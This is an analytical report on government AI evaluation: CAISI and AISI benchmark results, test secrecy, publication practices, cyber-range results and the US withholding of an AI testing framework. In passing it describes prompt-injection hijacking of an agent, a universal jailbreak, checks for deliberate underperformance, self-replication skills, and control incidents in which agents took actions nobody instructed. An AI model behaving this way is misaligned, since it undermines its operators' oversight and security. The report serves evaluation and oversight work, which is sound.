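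### Two objections to the DeepSeek V4 Pro report

The eight-month figure can be criticized for depending partly on tests that outsiders can't see. DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-5.5 by the most on three of the nine benchmarks. It scored 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, and 46% against 79% on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. On the capture-the-flag puzzles, it scored 32% against 71%. On the other six benchmarks, the gap was at most seven points.

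CAISI answers that it committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. It also says the two non-public tests are uncontaminated, meaning the models can't have seen the questions in training. The scores of DeepSeek's model fit this explanation. It was only five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of repairing software, but 16 points behind on the non-public PortBench. However, PortBench tests a different skill, so contamination may not fully explain the difference.

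Secrecy can't explain all of the gap, because CAISI describes the capture-the-flag benchmark as public. Both models scored 96% or more on the three mathematics tests, which left hardly any room for a gap.

Committing to the tests in advance rules out picking them after seeing the scores, but the set may still favour one kind of ability. CAISI gives each of its five domains equal weight and splits that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. Of the nine benchmarks in the report, the three on which DeepSeek did worst get half of the total weight, because cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each. A user who mainly wants help with science or mathematics would find V4 Pro much closer to the frontier than the headline suggests. The set can also change between assessments. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, so that model's six-month lag is not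 strictly comparable with V4 Pro's eight months.

Another objection is that CAISI compared DeepSeek's prices with those of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, rather than a leading one. CAISI says it excluded American models that were significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This is fair if the question is where a buyer can get a given level of ability most cheaply. It is also the hardest comparison for DeepSeek, which was still cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

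CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so its figures leave out the money spent on failed attempts. A model that often fails after a long and expensive run would look cheaper than it is.

### Why AISI found a smaller gap

In July 2026, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Most of the apparent disagreement with CAISI's estimate of eight months disappears when the results are separated by model and type of test. The last row comes from Epoch AI's separate index of cyber ability, as reported in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

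| Open-weight model | Tester and type of test | Closed model at a similar level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
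| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 |

CAISI's eight-month figure refers to general ability, while AISI measured only cyber skills. Both tested GLM-5.2's cyber ability and matched it to the same American model, using different tasks and methods. Their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

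AISI's headline range also leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag in long attacks. On the simulated network The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the leading cyber model even when it came out. This lag is therefore at least seven months, close to CAISI's figure. AISI gives less weight to its simulated networks because it has so few of them.

AISI's method is different. It finds an older closed model with a similar score and counts the months between the two releases, so it doesn't need a trend line. But the comparison date can only be one on which a company released a model. AISI also gives every model the same number of tokens, although token prices vary widely. At the developers' prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run,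 an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. With equal budgets, the gap might be smaller, at least for tasks the cheaper model can sometimes do.

A lag in months is measured against earlier models, so it can be short even when the gap in ability is wide. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on short cyber tasks, but it scored 21% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview, released two months earlier, scored 57%. AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had written that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's had arrived, and named GLM-5.3 as one. That was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a defender who had planned for four to seven months would have been about right.

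### Secret questions and public checks

Testers keep questions secret because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet. Once a question and its answer are public, a later model may reproduce the answer from its training data instead of working it out. But secrecy also means outsiders have to trust the tester, because they can't check the questions for wrong answers, ambiguous wording or tasks that favour one developer's tools.

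A neutral host can ease this problem. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform on which data owners contribute unpublished datasets and developers volunteer models for testing (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the tests, so developers never get the questions. It will publish a leaderboard that lists each model, dataset, task and metric, along with the score and its uncertainty. The platform opened with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests. The platform covers AI tasks in general, not specifically dangerous abilities.

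Outsiders will be able to see what NIST measured and how precisely, but they still won't see the questions. To check the results, they need either another trusted body to run the same private test or NIST to release old questions once it has replaced them.

Test questions are also harder to keep secret with closed models. CAISI's private questions leave its control when it tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, but not when it tests Chinese open-weight models on its own servers. There is no sign that any company has trained on these questions, but a leak would make American models look better in later comparisons.

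### Testing the same thing in several countries

Two testers can get different scores for the same model, even on public questions. CAISI says its results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment two weeks later. Neither document explains the difference. The 2.6-point difference is too small to affect any conclusion about GLM-5.2, but it is about a third of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over that model in the joint assessment.

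Joint tests by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science can help explain such differences. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the joint test of agents. Britain led the part on cyber security, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks, which covered nine languages, including English, French and Telugu. The stated aim was to study the problems of testing agents, and the models' scores were secondary.

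One problem was that translating a test changes it. The participants found the tasks fairly easy to translate, but the simulated tools were harder because they are computer code. The participants had to discuss which parts of the code to translate, and agreed to follow each language's usual coding practice as far as possible. Some of the original datasets used a language model to imitate the tools, so the same action could produce different results. The participants wrote those tools by hand so that agents in every language would face the same situation.

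They also had to agree on what counted as safe. An agent passed on a malicious request only if it refused outright, and it failed on a harmless request if it refused. In tasks with vague instructions, an agent also failed if it couldn't use its tools or didn't understand the request. A low safety score in Kiswahili or Telugu could therefore mean that the agent behaved dangerously, or only that it was bad at the language. To help distinguish these, human reviewers separately recorded whether the agent's output was comprehensible, consistent and free of invented details.

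The number of tasks also limits what the participants could conclude about languages. The datasets contained 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks. With a pass rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for 79 tasks extends about 11 points either way, so a difference of a few points between two languages could be due to chance. Comparing results on the same task across languages is more precise than comparing the averages, provided the translations are equally good.

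Two language models judged the agents' work, and people then reviewed it. An earlier exercise had used one judge, and the participants added a second to measure more reliably how well such judges perform. One of the two supported only English, according to its developer. The participants counted how often each judge disagreed with the human reviewers about whether an agent had passed. But the reviewers could see the judges' verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher than the recorded rate.

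## What is published, in what form and for whom

Government testers usually give their findings to the model's developer first and to the public later, if at all. They report their work in several forms because a developer needs enough detail about a weakness to reproduce and fix it, while a company's security staff mainly need to know what to do.

| Form | What it contains | What it leaves out | How soon it appears |
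|---|---|---|---|
| Private report to the developer | Weaknesses, in enough detail to repair them | The public never gets it | Usually before release |
| Passage in a system card | The developer's summary of the government's tests | Most of the method, and anything the developer prefers to omit | On or near release day |
| Technical report on a named model | Scores, test conditions and limitations | Details of dangerous tasks | From shortly before release to about five weeks after |
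| Pooled report | Trends across many models | Names of models and companies | About two months after the newest model it covers |
| Research paper | Methods and statistics in full | Often the newest models | Often months after the tests |
| Open-source tool | Software and some public tests | The tester's private tasks | At any time |
| Guidance | Recommended practice | Most test results | Often months, with time for comments on drafts |
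| Incident report | What went wrong and what the tester will change | Full records of the runs | A week after discovery, in AISI's July 2026 case |

Delays in publication affect what readers can do with a finding. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model would attack outsiders. AISI published the results on 28 September, so customers used the model for 25 days without them. The gap was shorter for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Constantin, AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. It published its report on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI's system card.

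A system card comes out sooner, but the developer writes it and decides how much of the government's testing to describe. Readers can check that description only if the tester also publishes a report.

### The Trends Report

AISI publishes its pooled results mainly in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of 18 December 2025. The report combines two years of tests on more than 30 systems and focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI doesn't label models or companies in the results because it wanted to show general trends, not rank developers. Most of the report's charts plot scores against release dates, with a line showing the best score so far.

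A well-informed reader can sometimes guess which model set a new record, because release dates are public and few companies make leading models. This doesn't work when two companies release models close together, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on the same day in September 2026. The two systems in AISI's comparison of safeguards, called Model A and Model B, are much harder to identify, because AISI gives only the period, 2024 to 2025, and the six-month gap between their releases.

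The dates can also mislead, because for some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted its score at the original release date. If a company released a model in January and improved it by August, AISI would plot the August version's score in January. AISI acknowledges that this makes early models look better than they were and progress look slower.

Readers can judge how precise the averages are, but they can't recalculate the averages or their standard errors because AISI published only combined results, not the score for each task. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model, so a model that succeeded three times scored 0.3 on that task. The standard error is the standard deviation of these task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. With 64 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, it would be 0.4/8, or five percentage points.

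The pooled format lets AISI cover subjects that a report on one model rarely would. On 11 tests of skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for cases of a model reasoning about deliberately underperforming, and found none. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

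A minister deciding whether to prepare for more capable models can use such trends without knowing which systems were tested. The trends are of little use to a company choosing an AI assistant, which can't tell, for example, whether the assistant it is considering is one of the recent systems vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Because the results are anonymous, they also put no public pressure on the developer of a weak system to improve it.

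AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its blog listed no second one by late October 2026.

### What names add

In 2026 AISI published several reports on named models. In its July comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, and matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. CAISI had also named Opus 4.6, so readers could see that the two bodies agreed.

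Naming the models also lets readers see whether an advance is confined to one company. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that recent gains in cyber ability went beyond a single family of models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already done well, so a similar result from OpenAI made it less likely that the gains came from one company's unusual method.

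The drawback is that readers may turn small differences into rankings. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest set of short tasks, higher than Mythos Preview's 68.6%. In April, AISI had reported that Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks. Mythos Preview's two scores may come from different sets of tasks, but they differ by more than the gap between the two models, so the ranking means little.

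Digital Today's story, taken from the blockchain news outlet CoinPost, reported the scores more accurately than the test conditions needed to interpret them. It used AISI's old name and described the cyber range as a simulation of real networks and their defences, although the range had no active defenders.

### Changes that developers made

The clearest evidence that government tests change products comes from the developers. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. Combined with an attack that hijacked the agent, the weaknesses could have let an outsider take control of the session, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses within one business day of CAISI's report. The same month, Anthropic said that a universal jailbreak found by government testers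 had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack.

These cases are good evidence because the companies admitted a flaw and described both the finding and the repair, but the companies also chose which cases to publish. A developer has little reason to announce that it received a warning and did nothing, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of findings leads to a change. In its factsheet on the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute says that its findings strengthen companies' safeguards but gives no example.

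The case of GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the company then tightened the safeguards for launch. AISI's results may have contributed, but OpenAI had its own reasons to act, having given the model its highest cyber risk rating. AISI finished testing only four days before the system card came out, which is enough time to adjust a filter or an access rule but probably not to design a new system of safeguards.

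### Guidance for other organisations

Most companies don't build frontier models, but they need advice on defending themselves against people who use them. In April 2026 British ministers wrote an open letter asking business leaders to plan for rapid growth in AI abilities over the next year. The ministers said AISI gave the government an "independently verified, robust assessment of current capabilities". AISI is independent of the developers, but outsiders can't repeat most of its private tests, so "independently verified" is too strong if it refers to AISI's own results.

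The test results gave businesses a reason to act sooner, but the accompanying advice was the same as the government recommends for protection against ordinary attacks. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, written for the trade body's members, says that boards should follow a governance code, and that businesses should use Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme, and sign up for the National Cyber Security Centre's warnings.

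AISI's findings also reach people who might use the same models for defence. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* uses AISI's evaluations to explain why the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which helps protect the public sector, is exploring frontier models. AISI had already worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on similar advice, which AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces as the counterpart to its research on attacks.

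In July 2026 AISI published a case study in which its engineers used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems. AISI found that methods that took more human work, such as having a person guide the model, gave more conclusive and useful results. This finding is more practical for a security team than a score on a simulated network, but it comes from one short exercise in one organisation.

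American guidance is written more for people who run tests. Besides its advice on statistics and its draft on uplift, NIST has published a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The review is based on workshops with practitioners and a survey of the research literature.

In October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, issued advice on incidents like AISI's. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They include technical controls, monitoring, collecting evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before a restart. The last three are coordinating with the people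 affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, so a tester can't dismiss an attack on an outsider merely because the instructions didn't forbid it. This matters because AISI had not told its agents what they could do on the open internet in July 2026.

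### Testing before the government buys

A government can also use test results when it buys AI for its own staff. In the first half of 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. Under the agreement, CAISI is to support the evaluation of AI during procurement for USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and use AI models.

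This could give CAISI's work more influence than a public report has. A developer can ignore an unflattering report more easily than a customer that makes good test results a condition of purchase. The government could set such a condition without a new law.

However, buyers need different tests from the ones national security officials want. A model's ability to break into a network does little to show whether it can safely handle an agency's email. CAISI's test of how often hidden instructions divert an agent from its task is much more relevant. The agreement is evidence of a plan, but there is no public example yet of an agency choosing or rejecting a model because of a CAISI evaluation.

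### Tools for researchers

AISI's most important contribution to academic research may be its software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, chooses the prompts and the tools the model may use, and sets a scoring rule. The rule can check for an exact answer or use another model to judge the response. Inspect runs the tasks and records what the model does at each step.

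Without such a framework, every research group has to write its own code to connect to models, run tools and store results. Small differences in that code can change a score, as CAISI's results on public benchmarks suggest. If two groups share the framework and publish their settings, they can rule out many of these differences.

AISI has since added to Inspect. In November 2024 it released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests, followed in August 2025 by a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes. Inspect Cyber helps researchers build tests in which agents attack simulated targets, and Inspect Scout helps them analyse the records of each run. In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which made public parts of the wider system behind its evaluations.

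Some prominent testers have adopted Inspect. METR moved to it from its own platform, Vivaria, and Epoch AI uses it to run benchmarks. These adoptions are better evidence of use than a download count, because an automated system may download the same software thousands of times. They are weaker evidence of use at universities, where researchers may use Inspect for a single paper or not at all.

Researchers can use AISI's open tools to repeat its procedure, but they can't fully reproduce its results because AISI keeps its most sensitive tasks private. Inspect is also widely used, so a scoring error in it could lead several groups to the same wrong answer and make them appear to confirm one another. But anyone can read Inspect's code and find such an error, which isn't possible with a developer's private software.

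### How Zero Energy reached the public

AISI's Zero Energy results, in which two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, appeared in several kinds of publication over two days. The technical report has the fullest account of the results' limits. According to Zorz, it covers the disabled safeguards, the missing security team and the router mistake. AISI also says in the report that the machines had only the security updates available before September 2026, that the goal was narrow, and that it had not measured how much the models could help a human attacker.

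AISI gave the most prominence to its warning that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. The warning appears in the second of the two sentences in the technical report's abstract and again in the second paragraph of AISI's blog post. Neither the abstract nor the post's opening paragraphs mention the router mistake, although AISI discusses it elsewhere.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, did not include the warning in a post on X that day. Constantin quotes him as writing that the models "blew through" the tests and that "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Both statements are true, but a reader who saw only the post would learn nothing about how AISI ran the tests. The press also repeated the post's wording. Constantin used "blew through" in a headline, and "for a lot longer" appeared in the summary of an Engadget article by Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's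 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the same day. According to its subheading, the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

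The advice to expose fewer systems holds up well despite the router mistake. If a model can take over a hardened network once it has a foothold, a company has more reason to prevent it from gaining that foothold. Zero Energy gives less direct support to the advice to update faster, because the models devised new techniques and AISI has not established that the latest updates would have stopped them. Fast updates are still sensible because AI also helps attackers exploit flaws that software makers have already fixed.

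Press reports often left the caveats out of their headlines and summaries, the parts that most people see. Constantin's subheading and Thesis9's summary both mention that the safeguards were off, but the headlines and summaries of four other reports don't: Shanklin's article; Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026); Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP; and CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). None of the six mentions the router mistake in its headline or summary.

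Several outlets also led with the fastest run, which took just over five hours, rather than the typical one. Thesis9 points out that some coverage made a worse comparison, between the model's five hours and the five months people had spent building the range. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster a model is than a human attacker.

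The warning about safeguards matters most to the general public, because without it a reader could easily conclude that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription can now break into a well-protected company. The router mistake matters more to security staff, who have to decide which defences to strengthen. Security staff were also more likely to learn of the mistake, since Zorz listed it in a specialist publication, along with the disabled Windows protection and the old security updates. Thesis9's longer account for general readers covered the router but not the Windows protection or the updates.

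AISI could put its caveats in the same sentence as the result, so that a journalist would have to cut them deliberately. For example, it could say that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and a foothold inside the network, took control in all 12 runs.

### Whether citizens read any of this

The British government says it published the Trends Report to improve public understanding and build trust. These aims can conflict, because people who understood the tests well might trust some products, or the government's handling of them, less. In the factsheet, the government also calls AISI's work "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development".

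There appears to be no public evidence on whether either aim has succeeded. News sites in Britain, the United States, Pakistan and Singapore carried the Zero Energy story, but that doesn't show that people read it, understood it or changed what they did. Nobody seems to have published a survey on whether people have heard of AISI's findings or used them to choose a chatbot or protect an account.

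AISI could use surveys to find out how the public understands its test results. For the Trends Report, it surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots to research the 2024 election in the week before it. It could ask a similar sample whether they had heard of a recent test and what they thought it meant. It could also show some people a headline and others the full result with its caveats, then ask both groups whether the public version of the model could do what the tested version did.

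## What to withhold, and the American halt to public reports

Every government tester keeps some findings secret. AISI, for example, holds back its most sensitive tasks. In June 2026 the White House reportedly went much further and told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Two months later the White House finished a framework for testing new models but has refused to release it. How much of this secrecy makes sense depends on what a published report could reveal and what people lose without it.

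### What publication risks and what it gains

Attackers could use a detailed report of a weakness that the developer has not yet repaired. In 2025 CAISI privately told OpenAI about flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and the public heard about them after OpenAI had fixed them. A short delay does the public little harm. But nobody can repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the tester has to decide how much to describe. One option is to publish the consequence without the method, as CAISI did when it reported that GLM-5.2 would help develop software attacks. Attackers could have discovered this by trying the model, but without the report most companies' security staff would not have known to prepare for it.

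Some defenders need the details before everyone else. AISI, for example, told GitHub and the people affected by its July 2026 incident before it told the public.

Test questions lose their value if they leak, so CAISI keeps its PortBench questions private. But it published the scores and explained how it weighted each test. Readers could therefore see how heavily DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag depended on a few benchmarks, and DeepSeek had something specific to dispute. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, who makes a similar distinction about the government's secret cyber benchmark. Chilson accepts there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none "to hide how the program works".

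An intelligence agency may need to keep more than the test questions secret. If the NSA tested models on software flaws that only it knew about, publishing the test would reveal the flaws. The agency could still give a developer the results for its own model and tell the public whether the model had crossed the threshold for special treatment. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director decides when to share such assessments with developers and researchers, as Republican senator Budd (2026) points out in a letter to the White House.

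Developers have commercial secrets, including the existence and abilities of models they haven't announced. Testers can usually avoid revealing these secrets by waiting until a model's release to publish their findings, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Voluntary access is harder to protect, because a developer that dislikes a report can refuse to supply its next model. Testers can avoid this by leaving out names, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does, but they then lose any public pressure on developers. Weapons testers can be blunter, because an army can't easily refuse to let its own government test a vehicle. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Congress put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of live-fire tests in 1986, following allegations that the Army had given Congress a false picture of how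 well its Bradley armoured vehicle performed. AI testers could get some of the same independence by agreeing on publication terms before a test starts. A developer could then ask them to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but could not veto a conclusion it disliked.

Openness may also make a tester's reassurances easier to believe. Readers of AISI's frank account of the July incident have more reason to trust AISI when it next reports that a test went safely. METR, the outside reviewer, can examine records that would be unsafe or unfair to publish in full, such as those involving members of the public.

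All of these compromises give the public at least a late or partial account. The American decisions of 2026 are controversial largely because the government rejected or ignored most of these compromises.

### The June instruction

The public learned of the halt from a Wall Street Journal report on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the order on frontier AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which came from unnamed sources. Administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. CAISI was to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

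According to the Journal, officials were increasingly worried that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. In its quoted reply, the White House said only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. Some officials disagreed with the new arrangement because they thought the order gave another group work that CAISI already did.

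The order assigned the classified benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber security agency, CISA. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has described CISA as "in tatters", with a third of its staff gone and no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. Outsiders cannot tell whether the secret process works better than CAISI's public one did.

Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold attack methods, but a weaker reason to withhold whole assessments, because CAISI's public reports consisted mostly of scores, comparisons and prices. Budd made a version of this argument in a letter on 26 June, which supported the NSA's role and the aim of securing critical infrastructure but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". As an example, Budd cited the weaknesses CAISI had found in DeepSeek's models, because knowing about them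 could help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Keeping those findings secret would have left American companies more exposed.

CAISI was poorly placed to resist. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job, and attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

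### A framework for selected readers

The June order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their strongest models. The government finished it around the start of August. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. The order doesn't require the government to publish the framework.

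The public knows about its contents only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing that draws on press reports, adds detail about the review of up to 30 days. The developer would hold the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model.

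According to Mitchell, people defending the secrecy cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing. The second reason is weak, because governments often publish unfinished documents for comment, as NIST did in November with its draft guidance on uplift. A company that might have to delay a product also needs to know the current rules, even if they will change. Theresa Payton, the White House's chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that no one had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

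Secrecy could undermine the programme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry worries that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, warned in September that keeping the framework from other companies could entrench the most powerful laboratories. They also wanted Congress to see the framework while it works on its own rules for frontier AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

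On the day of the August briefings, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its "opaque standards" for judging a model's security risk (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). On 13 August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary about CAISI's lack of a permanent leader and asked why the centre had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework by 10 September.

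### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government programme that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. It sued on 1 September.

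Protect Democracy argued that a slow answer would be nearly worthless, because new models were already going through the review and California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal rules. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also objected that no law had authorised the process and that the administration had retaliated against AI companies before. A voluntary scheme needs less legal authority than a compulsory one, so the objection about legal authority depends on how free companies are to refuse. That freedom has been in doubt since June, when the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that took its two models offline.

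The first records, 132 pages in all, arrived in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The pages showed little except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, said it was withholding every record it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite a September agreement between the two sides. Whether the refusal broke the agreement depends on the terms, since an agency can promise to search for documents by a certain date and still claim that the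 law lets it withhold them.

The government did have to supply an index of what it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), it lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

| Withheld record | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a law on sharing cyber security information, confidential government deliberation or legal advice |
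| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Confidential government deliberation or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners", 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security, the same information-sharing law, confidential business information |

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so the government's claim to it is hard to reconcile with an earlier White House statement. In August an unnamed White House official implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified, and said this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. Protect Democracy notes that the June order calls for classifying only the benchmarking process. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the unnamed official may have been mistaken, but the government's public statements don't explain the discrepancy.

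Its claim to confidential deliberation can also be challenged. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who made a separate request for the framework, told Mitchell that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". The seven-page framework looks final, since officials presented it to companies four days after its date. The draft order of 24 May has a better claim to protection, because officials need to discuss drafts frankly. It is also the only record the government identified as covering the framework's legal basis. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

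The business information exemption has a stronger basis. The government says it drew the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, and a rival could use such a list to poach customers. But the government could publish the number and types of partner organisations, and the criteria for choosing them, without naming anyone.

CNBC reported in July, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was choosing who could use the strongest models. The index partly confirms that report. In it, the government acknowledges sending AI companies 28 messages that identify partners cleared for early access, though it withheld the messages themselves. The names came from the companies' own lists, so the companies probably proposed customers and the government approved them.

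### What stopped and what continued

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the testing centre, by then called CAISSI, "has stopped publishing its research". This is not literally true. NIST lists two assessments from July, one of GLM-5.2 and one of Kimi K3 conducted jointly with AISI, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 from September. Guidance on AI incidents followed in October, and the draft on uplift came out 16 days after the AP story.

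The centre published model assessments more often after the June instruction. It published three assessments of Chinese models in the seven months from 30 September 2025 to 1 May 2026, and another three in the two months from mid-July to mid-September 2026.

The later publications and their dates fit two explanations. The instruction may have applied to American models but not Chinese ones. That would make political sense, because reports on weaknesses in Chinese models serve the administration's aim of promoting American AI. But the centre hadn't published a separate assessment of an American model since 2024, so the instruction would have blocked reports the centre might have written rather than ended a regular series. Alternatively, the pause may have covered everything at first, and officials may have relaxed it by July.

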